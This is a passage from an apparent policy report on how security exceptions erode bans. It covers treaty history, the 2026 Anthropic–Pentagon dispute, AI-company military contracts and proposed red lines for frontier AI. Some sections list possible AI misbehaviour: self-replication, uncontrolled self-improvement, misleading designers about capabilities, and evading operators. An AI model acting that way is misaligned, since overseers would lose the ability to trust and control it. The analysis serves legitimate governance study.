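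Most of this research describes what drafters write, and the part that examines what happens later is less reassuring. Between 1950 and 1994, members of GATT, the main trade agreement, invoked its clause for emergency import limits 150 times. A member that did so was supposed to compensate the countries it hurt or accept retaliation, but Helfer reports that both practices dwindled to a trivial role. Instead, members had to show that conditions for an emergency existed, and other members could challenge that claim before the World Trade Organization's dispute body. Several did so when the United States imposed tariffs on steel in 2002.

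Human rights treaties provide evidence closer to national security, because some of them let governments suspend certain rights in an emergency. Helfer describes two studies of who used these clauses between 1976 and 2007 and how rights fared, and concludes that the clauses "appear to matter least where they are needed most". Stable democracies with strong courts used them most often. They generally said which rights they were suspending and for how long, and one study found no sign that their violations increased. Governments that answered to neither courts nor voters used the clauses less often. When they did, they gave little information, renewed the suspension for years, and committed more abuses, including abuses of rights that governments may not suspend even in an emergency.

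These findings suggest that an exception is less likely to erode a ban when someone other than its user decides whether it applies. Most of the security exceptions in this comparison leave that decision to the user, including the waivers for pathogen research and the national security exclusion in the EU's AI Act.

The chemical weapons and landmine treaties suggest that exceptions help a ban keep its members, but they don't prove it. The chemical weapons treaty has an exception for police and has lost no members. The landmine treaty's negotiators refused the United States an exception for Korea. The United States never joined, and five members have left. No one knows whether an exception for Korea would have persuaded the United States to sign, or whether an exception for invaded countries would have kept Finland in. If the United States had signed, its allies might have found leaving more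 embarrassing. But an exception for invaded countries would have released Ukraine, the member most likely to use mines on a large scale, and many other governments think they might be invaded one day. With that exception, the treaty might have kept all its members but restrained few of them in war.

Helfer's figures on withdrawal suggest that the landmine exits are unusual. From 1945 to 2004, states left multilateral agreements 1,546 times, but they left only 191 of the 5,416 agreements on the UN's register. That is an average of about eight exits for each treaty that anyone left, which suggests that withdrawals cluster. Some of this clustering is harmless, because states often leave an old treaty when they join its updated version. The landmine exits also came close together, but those states were not moving to an updated treaty.

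### How much can thirteen cases show?

Eight conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 256 ways, and thirteen bans are too few to distinguish between those combinations. Several of the conditions also tend to occur together. For example, governments usually keep stocks of the things they want and tend to write their own waivers for them. These cases therefore can't be used to estimate statistically how much each condition contributes.

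The cases are not independent either. Later drafters learned from earlier failures, and San Francisco's ban served as a model for other cities. Scharre and Lamberth think successful treaties make later ones easier, as the landmine ban probably did for cluster munitions. If so, several of the successes may be copies of one earlier success. The gas, bullet and bombing rules of 1899 also came from a single conference.

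Successful agreements are also more likely to be recorded. Scharre and Lamberth's list has six informal arrangements, three of them tacit, and none failed outright. This is probably because a tacit understanding that broke down after a month left nothing for historians to find, whereas a broken treaty leaves a text, though it might mean that informal restraint works well. The same bias may make bans on weapons that turned out to be useless look stronger than they are, because nobody has had a reason to challenge them.

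Another difficulty is that a ban that has held so far may still erode. An observer in early 1914 would have scored the ban on gas shells as a success, and one in 2023 would have scored the landmine ban as a success in the five states that later left it.

Scoring bans before their outcomes are known would avoid most of these problems. Live face scanning in the EU is the only case in the table that can still be scored this way. Its total of 6 is close to the scores of the bans that eroded, mainly because police want the technology, may own it, and work under a rule with many conditions. If the predictors are sound, several member states are likely to widen their use of it within a few years, probably after an attack and under the national security exclusion. It would count against the predictors if judges regularly refused requests or if governments did not relabel police work as national security.

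## What happened when AI companies' limits met military demand?

AI companies write their own bans into usage policies or published principles, which they can change without anyone else's agreement. OpenAI deleted its ban on military uses in 2024, and Google deleted its pledges on weapons and surveillance in 2025. Anthropic loosened its terms for government customers but kept two bans. In 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for keeping them and signed contracts with its competitors.

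### How the published policies changed

After staff protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google let the contract lapse and named four kinds of AI that it would not pursue. These included weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Other companies took over the Maven work. In February 2025 Google deleted the list. Two executives explained the change by saying that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security.

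OpenAI's usage policy forbade "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company rewrote it without those words. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) describes the deletion as silent. The new policy still barred customers from developing weapons or harming people. OpenAI said the old wording would have blocked work it supported, such as cybersecurity tools for the Pentagon's research agency. That objection to a broad ban was fair, but an explicit exception for cybersecurity would have addressed it. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones.

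Both companies withdrew their limits. Neither had to give notice or reasons, whereas Finland had to give both before it could buy mines again. The main restraint was what employees and customers might think, and that has weakened. Google's staff had less power to stop its new Pentagon deal in 2026 than they had over Project Maven, according to Fortune (2026).

Anthropic instead listed exceptions to its policy. In June 2024 it said it could relax the policy for selected government agencies, for example to let them analyse foreign intelligence, while keeping its bans on weapons, domestic surveillance and malicious hacking. By January 2026 its terms for the military had expanded to allow offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a Northern District of California ruling in the lawsuit that followed. The terms still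 forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic had no way to check that the military kept to those two bans. The Pentagon and its contractors ran the model on their own systems, and once Anthropic had handed over the model, the company could not see what users typed, change the model or shut it down.

### An ultimatum with a deadline

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude, Anthropic's model, on its internal AI platform, and told the company to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans, partly for technical reasons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons alone, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, the Pentagon already buys Americans' location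 records from commercial brokers, and a capable model could turn millions of them into profiles of individuals.

On 4 December, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed exceptions. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, Anthropic said the military could call the company in real time to ask for one. The company would then have decided whether to grant a waiver. Waivers tend to erode a ban least when someone other than the user grants them, but the Pentagon could not accept that arrangement. Michael later described it as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". His worry is understandable, since a commander facing incoming missiles can't wait for a company to respond.

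On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that bars a supplier from sensitive government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that can compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The threats were contradictory, because he was proposing to label as a danger to the military a company he also treated as indispensable to it.

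Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" allow the two uses. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. About an hour later Hegseth forbade all military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

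Michael gave the Pentagon's reasons for the designation in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic wanted to restrict the military beyond what the law requires, was attacking the Pentagon in the press during negotiations, and might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. He added that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude during active fighting. Anthropic replied that it had no access to models once the military was running them, and that the Pentagon tested each new version before using it. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to the operation in question.

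### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two statutes that must be challenged in different courts, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation later that month. In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to do the same. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in military supply during a war.

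Lin issued her final ruling on 27 August. By then the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could access a model already in use, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect. Lin concluded that officials had violated the company's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them, and had denied it a fair hearing. She also struck down the order to military contractors and blocked agencies from carrying out Trump's wider ban, but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal.

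On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) cites limits that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had stopped it from doing things government users asked for. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure what it could rely on. The majority held that officials had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's fear of AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

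The courts disagreed partly because they applied different statutes. The law before Lin covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, while the law before the D.C. Circuit covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" one. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully control, even without ill intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the majority as focusing on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA is a trade group that had filed a brief for Anthropic. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at deceptive sabotage. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon thinks unreasonable.

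The two courts also looked at different safeguards. Lin examined the two contractual bans, which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce, while the appeals court gave weight to refusals that come from training. One refusal the government cited involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic fixed the problem when it found out. The majority's worry about unpredictable refusals is reasonable, but the military version had fewer trained limits, and dropping the contractual bans would not have removed any of them.

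On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by mid-November. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

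In most of the earlier cases, officials cited security to exempt themselves from a ban, but here they used a security law against the company that wrote the ban. Other suppliers must now weigh the risk of being penalized for keeping a limit rather than for breaking one. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: its technology will not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions about people. Tech Policy Press found this perplexing, since the first two look just like the demands that had ended Anthropic's deal.

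The contract's wording explains how the Pentagon could accept the limits. It allows "all lawful purposes", then says that the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where the law or the Pentagon's own policy requires human control. This forbids only what the Pentagon's own rules forbid, whereas Anthropic's ban applied regardless of those rules.

The surveillance clause at first ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. After widespread criticism, OpenAI negotiated new wording and published it on 2 March.

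- Nobody may "intentionally" use the system to carry out surveillance of Americans at home.
- The Pentagon understands this to forbid "deliberate" tracking or monitoring, including with personal data bought from companies.
- Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) need a separate agreement before they can use the service.

The mention of purchased data is an improvement because it covers one of the gaps that worried Anthropic. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could be redefined. When the NSA collects foreigners' messages in bulk, it also picks up Americans' messages and calls this "incidental" collection. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept that the caveat was a "get out of jail free card". Outsiders cannot settle the argument because OpenAI has published only extracts from the contract.

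OpenAI argues that its agreement protects people better than Anthropic's did because it does not depend on wording alone. The model runs only in the cloud, where OpenAI operates its own filters and can watch for forbidden uses, and staff with security clearance work alongside the military. OpenAI also says that a fully autonomous weapon would have to carry the model on board, which the agreement does not allow. This argument is weaker for a drone with a reliable data link, which could take orders from a distant computer. Still, the two agreements are closer than their wording suggests, because Anthropic had stricter bans but no means of checking them, while OpenAI can partly check its looser ones.

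OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen the limits. In the published extracts, though, only a Pentagon directive on testing is dated, and the clause about human control has no date. OpenAI can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms, but it could then face the same treatment as the last supplier that disagreed with Hegseth.

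Google's April 2026 agreement is weaker still. eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* reports that under the agreement the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The condition about human oversight may apply to surveillance as well as weapons. The agreement gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions.

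| | Anthropic's military terms, January 2026 | OpenAI, February and March 2026 | Google, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Forbidden | Forbidden where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | "Should not" happen without appropriate oversight |
| Surveillance of Americans | Mass surveillance forbidden | Forbidden if intentional | Mass surveillance "should not" happen, perhaps with the same qualification |
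| Safety filters | The company cannot see or use them | The company runs them | The company must help change them if the government asks |

### The government's own limits

Contracts that allow every lawful use are only as strict as the law, and little of the law specifically covers military AI. *All Lawful Use*, an analysis on the blog Astral Codex Ten, finds that only Pentagon policy specifically regulates autonomous weapons, although the general laws of war also apply to them.

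The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that weapons let people "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not say that a person must approve each target, and "appropriate" is open to interpretation. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that shoot down missiles aimed at a ship or base, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Because the directive doesn't clearly require human control, OpenAI's clause on autonomous weapons may rule out very little.

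In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework for AI in national security that came closer to a list of red lines. It banned agencies from using AI to track people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights, to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone, or to remove humans from decisions about using nuclear weapons. An agency's chief AI officer could waive the safety steps required for other risky uses, but not these bans. Several of the bans were still open to redefinition. For example, an agency that tracks protesters partly because it suspects a crime is not tracking them "solely" for protesting.

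Civilian agencies follow AI rules from the White House budget office. The Trump administration replaced the 2024 version in April 2025 but kept much of its structure. Agencies must test "high-impact" AI, assess its effects and keep people in charge of it, or stop using it. Each agency's chief AI officer can waive these duties in writing, for instance if meeting them would be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The rules exclude national security systems.

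| Rule | Route by which it can erode | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | Waiver by the deputy secretary, and a loose standard | OpenAI's February 2026 contract cites the 2023 version |
| National security framework, 2024 | Redefinition of "solely" and similar words | Doubtful |
| Budget office rules, 2025 | Scope exclusion for national security, and waivers by each agency | In force since April 2025 |

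The framework's status is doubtful because it grew out of Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The administration told agencies to review what they had done under that order, but it did not announce in 2025 that it had withdrawn the framework. The directive and the budget office's rules therefore appear to be the main limits in force in late 2026, and both let an organisation grant itself an exception.

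### Can a supplier hold out against a customer with alternatives?

Anthropic kept its two bans, but the Pentagon still got powerful AI on the terms it wanted. Hegseth had told the company in February that he had many other vendors. On 1 May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to run AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use", the German broadcaster DW reports. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) adds Oracle to the list. This is the third-party route, in which a customer restricted by one company's ban goes to other companies.

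Refusing a single project has the same limit. Google withdrew in February from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware, but its withdrawal did not end the project. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said at the time of Google's deal that avoiding dependence on one vendor was a priority. A military with this policy will nearly always be able to replace a supplier that refuses.

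A supplier has more leverage if its product is better than the alternatives. In April 2026, weeks after the designation, officials from several agencies were discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's newest model at the time, and news reports said the NSA had begun deploying it. Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with the claim that the company was a threat. But a product's lead may last only months, and the government can respond by compelling the supplier, as Hegseth's second threat showed.

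Anthropic's refusal still seems to have had some effect on its competitors. It led the public to judge OpenAI's deal by its terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and within days OpenAI had added the clause on purchased data. OpenAI also said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. If all the suppliers insisted on the same minimum limits, the Pentagon could not avoid them by changing vendors. Google's later contract suggests that competition is instead pushing companies away from a shared minimum.

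### Should companies be drawing these lines at all?

The strongest case for the Pentagon is that voters can remove a president who misuses the army but can't remove the head of an AI company. This argument has little to do with sabotage. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses of something the military depends on. Thayer writes for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, and filed a brief for the Pentagon. The objection doesn't depend on Anthropic's views. A different chief executive could use the same power to block help for an ally, which would alarm many people who admire Amodei's stand.

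That argument gives the Pentagon a good reason to buy elsewhere, which Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do. But it does little to justify forbidding every military contractor to deal with Anthropic, the part of the government's response that Lin struck down. The narrower exclusion that the appeals court upheld looks more like an ordinary purchasing decision, but it also bars other contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work and marks an American company as a security risk. Anthropic argues that companies will now fear punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

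The democratic argument also depends on which elected officials decide. In this dispute the executive branch was the customer, wrote the policies that define much of what is "lawful", and ruled on its own waivers. Congress is elected too, and Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) warns that without new laws, the companies' contracts remain open to loopholes. McGill University's *AI red lines* (2026) summarises the argument of Emmanuelle Vaast, a professor there, that "all lawful purposes" is too broad a limit and that safeguards should not rest on the decisions of individual companies or governments. A statute would bind the Pentagon even if it replaced Anthropic with OpenAI or Google.

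## Which proposed red lines for frontier AI could survive a security claim?

A company's red line binds only that company, and a government that dislikes it can buy from a competitor. Since 2024, scientists and campaigners have proposed lines that would bind governments and every developer.

### Four proposals

In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), met in Beijing. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that no AI system should do or be able to do:

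- "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance"
- "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence"
- "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or breach the treaties on biological and chemical weapons
- "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm"
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it is likely or able to cross the other lines

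The scientists wanted developers to have to show that their systems would stay within these lines.

In September 2025 two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) during the UN General Assembly. It urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people have signed, including Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the chemical weapons inspectorate. The organisers give examples of red lines but endorse none in particular. However, their list of next steps only had governments inviting or launching treaty negotiations by the end of 2026. Governments had announced no agreement on red lines by early December 2026.

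In December 2025 The Future Society also gathered 76 experts from 16 countries in London at the Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and the rule of law. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* groups their concerns into seven domains: manipulation and children's safety, loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, AI running critical infrastructure, autonomous weapons and military escalation, and human rights. Some suggestions were very specific, such as a ban on models that update themselves in real time and a requirement that a person confirm every lethal attack. The participants did not all agree on them.

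The most complete text is a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that thinks AI developers are on course for a catastrophe. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, each member "does not develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence", meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody knows how much computing such a system would require, so the draft forbids training any model with more than 10²⁴ operations and requires monitoring above 10²². The ban would cover training that companies have already done. Two openly available models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about four and five times the 10²⁴ limit.

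### Uses, behaviour and capabilities

The *Global Call* sorts its examples into uses of AI and behaviours of AI systems, but some of the "behaviours" are really capabilities.

| Line | Wording in the *Global Call* | What it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | No "delegation of nuclear launch authority, or critical command-and-control decisions, to AI systems" | Use |
| Autonomous weapons | No weapons that kill "without meaningful human control and clear human accountability" | Use |
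| Mass surveillance | No "use of AI systems for social scoring and mass surveillance" | Use |
| Cyberattacks | No "uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure" | Releasing a capability |
| Biological and chemical weapons | No deploying systems that "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction" | Capability |
| Self-replication and self-improvement | No systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization" | Capability and behaviour |

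Who asks for an exception to a red line depends partly on what the line bans. Requests to use AI for weapons or surveillance will come mostly from soldiers, police and spies, while no ministry is likely to request an AI system that deceives its operators. A ban on a capability applies to the developer before anyone has the system, so it resembles a ban on possessing a weapon, the type of ban that has lasted best. But a general-purpose model that can find flaws in an enemy's software can also find them in a country's own, so governments will want that capability even if they would give up using it to attack.

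The wording of two of the lines leaves room for security work. A military hacking unit could use AI agents without making an "uncontrolled release", as long as it kept them under control. A laboratory could automate its AI research for a year if its director signed off, since that would count as "explicit human authorization". Such lines may never need a security exception, but they forbid less than they first appear to. The IDAIS version of the second line is stricter because it requires human assistance as well as approval.

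### What governments have agreed so far

Domestic law provides little basis for red lines on frontier AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the European Union and 19 other places that host no leading AI developer, including Britain, Brazil, India and Kenya. It found 127 prohibitions relevant to general-purpose AI. Ninety forbid a use, and about half of those are binding law. Twenty-four forbid a capability, and only a fifth of those are binding. The other 13 forbid an outcome.

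Of the 127 prohibitions, one deals with weapons of mass destruction and none deals with offensive hacking. None specifies a level of capability at which it takes effect. The rules on loss of control share no threshold or trigger. India's guidelines, for example, call for a person to approve critical autonomous actions, while a framework in New South Wales calls for limits on self-replication and a real-time off switch. More than half of the prohibitions don't name anyone who would notice a breach.

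Schwab and colleagues left defence and national security out of their study because many of the laws they mapped exempt these fields, and governments often don't publish the rules for them. Their figures therefore describe civilian AI, and the binding bans probably don't apply to the bodies most likely to make a security claim.

The United States and China have made statements about human control of military AI but have no treaty on it. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement from the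 talks contains that agreement. China's account, as Thorbecke (2026) quotes it in *The AI arms race has a new front*, was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent's wording may require less, because an officer who approves whatever the AI recommends is involved in the decision but may not be in control of it.

Talks on autonomous weapons have gone further. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also produced the ban on blinding lasers. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian diplomat chairing the committee, suggested 30 days over two years, with a draft by 2028. Midway through the decisive conference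 in Geneva that November, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favour of a treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

The conference agreed on 21 November to spend two years developing rules but left open whether they will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from the United States and Russia. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that most states wanted a binding agreement, but countries with the technology were reluctant.

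The convention works by consensus, so one or two governments can hold up an agreement. The same problem led Canada to take the landmine ban outside the UN in 1996. The 98 states could follow Canada's example, but their treaty would not include the United States or Russia. Russia's absence from the landmine treaty was one reason five of its neighbours left it.

### Scoring the six lines

As a rough forecast, the table scores these proposed lines on the same eight conditions as the thirteen past bans. A higher total again means more reasons to expect erosion. The scores are still judgements, but hindsight can't have shaped them because nobody yet knows how these lines will fare. Self-replication and self-improvement have separate rows because their scores differ so much.

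| Proposed line | Wanted | Vague | No reprisal | Unseen | Self-granted | Outside supply | Still equipped | Threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled self-replication | 0 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 3 |
| AI in nuclear launch decisions | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 3½ |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | ½ | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5½ |
| Uncontrolled self-improvement | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 6½ |
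| Autonomous weapons | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Offensive cyber agents | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Mass surveillance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

The ban on uncontrolled self-replication looks easiest to keep, since no army gains from an AI system that copies itself onto computers the army can't reach. A breach would more likely come from an accident or a reckless individual than from a government asking for an exception.

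Leaders also have little reason to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. The main reason they might is fear that a first strike would kill them before they could respond. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter for this situation, though it apparently left the last step to a few officers. A ban is more likely to weaken through AI advice to leaders than through automated launch. Participants at the Athens Roundtable worried that fast AI analysis could shorten decision times until human oversight meant very little. A president with four minutes to act on a confident AI recommendation would still formally make the decision. Foreign inspectors won't get to examine this software, so other governments will have to take compliance largely on trust.

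The red line on biological and chemical weapons can rely on two treaties that already ban the weapons and don't exempt armed forces. Several Athens participants would rather ask international courts to apply those treaties to AI than negotiate a new one. Some requests for security exceptions would still come, because the treaties allow protective research and a defence laboratory may want a model that answers questions an ordinary one refuses. An outside body could handle a few such requests. The bigger problem is that once a developer publishes a capable model's weights, anyone can retrain it to remove the refusals without needing a security exception.

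Self-improvement is harder to restrain because AI companies want it for ordinary commercial reasons. Athens participants pointed out that companies already use AI to train and improve other AI systems, which makes any threshold look arbitrary. A company can also decide for itself that its researchers are still in charge.

Of the technologies that proposed red lines would restrict, security bodies most want autonomous weapons and cyber agents. Armed forces already use autonomous weapons and hacking tools, there are many suppliers, and an attack would make restraint look foolish. A ban on autonomous weapons would probably survive only in a narrower form, such as a ban on machines that hunt people without any geographical limit. A ban on offensive cyber agents might survive as a ban on releasing agents that nobody can recall.

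Mass surveillance meets every condition. The *Global Call* presents this line as one that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's culture and science agency, have adopted. The members, which include China, adopted only a non-binding recommendation. The word "mass" is also open to argument because an agency can describe any programme as targeted. Athens participants wanted to stop governments from using public cameras for political surveillance, but the EU's experience suggests that a government can do this lawfully by calling it national security.

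### Would a state break a rule that protects it?

Advocates of red lines argue that lines against losing control are different. The *Global Call* says that even rival governments share an interest in avoiding disasters that would cross their borders. Unlike a government that uses gas against an enemy, one that loses control of an AI system could be the first victim, even if inspectors missed the breach and allies didn't condemn it.

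Take the invented government for which a forbidden act is worth 45 points in a crisis. Suppose it would lose 1,000 points in a disaster, and that no other country would ever find out about the breach.

| Invented case | Chance of disaster that a breach adds | Expected cost | Against a gain of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival holds back, and the government thinks the risk is high | 10% | 100 | Obeys |
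| The rival holds back, and the government thinks the risk is low | 2% | 20 | Breaks the rule |
| The rival is going ahead anyway | 3%, on top of the rival's 10% | 30 | Breaks the rule |

The rule needs no enforcement when both governments see the danger and trust each other to hold back. In the second case, the government doesn't believe in the danger. In the third, it fully believes in the danger but can't escape it by holding back, because its rival has already created most of it.

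The people building the technology seem to reason as in the third case. The draft treaty cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a 10 to 25 per cent chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation. It also cites Elon Musk as suggesting that he joined the race because it would happen without him. The draft estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Athens participants expected governments and companies to argue that superficial human oversight is enough because beating China is in everyone's interest.

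The self-interest argument has mixed historical support. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting coded locks to its nuclear weapons in Europe, although no treaty required it, because an unauthorised launch would have endangered Americans too. But the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining the treaty that banned such weapons, and continued it after anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. American officials exempted about half of the projects stopped by the 2014 pause on pathogen research, although a leak would probably have struck Americans first. Governments seem to act on such dangers when they are obvious and the safeguard requires giving up little. An AI system that evades its operators may not look dangerous until late, and a country that stopped work on it could lose its lead.

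The safe limit is also unclear. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations, held in August and September 2025. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, but they split over whether red lines were a good way to deal with it. One forecaster said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger itself. A limit on "autonomous self-improvement" describes the risk but is hard to measure, and a test score that is easy to check may miss the risk. Others feared that a limit would come too early and block useful work, or come too late to be useful.

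The sample was small and not random, since the interviewers invited 182 people and 25 accepted. The interviewers defined a red line as a limit whose crossing should trigger "a big response", which is looser than a ban, so some who disliked the idea may have been rejecting a trigger for a response rather than a prohibition. Almost all participants favoured transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far companies have automated their research. Reports would not stop a government that invoked security, but they might let others see what it was doing.

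The computing limit in the draft treaty is meant to replace the unclear boundary with a number. It has the weakness that Schelling saw in "some gas", because no obvious line separates 10²⁴ operations from twice as many, and a government that wants more can always propose a slightly higher figure. The limit will also become a worse measure of danger as engineers learn to get more from each operation, so the draft bans some research on AI methods too.

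Limits on computing power are much easier to verify than bans on research. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, and the draft would require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in a monitored facility. To verify a research ban, inspectors would have to interview scientists and track where they work. The paper estimates that the leading companies have around 5,000 technical staff in total, but acknowledges that a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach unnoticed.

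Unlike inspections under a weapons ban, inspections here would mainly need to reassure a government that its rival is holding back, so that it doesn't find itself in the third case. But intelligence agencies use the data centres that would be inspected, and a government that fears exposing their work may refuse the inspections that would reassure its rival.

### Drafting for the day someone asks

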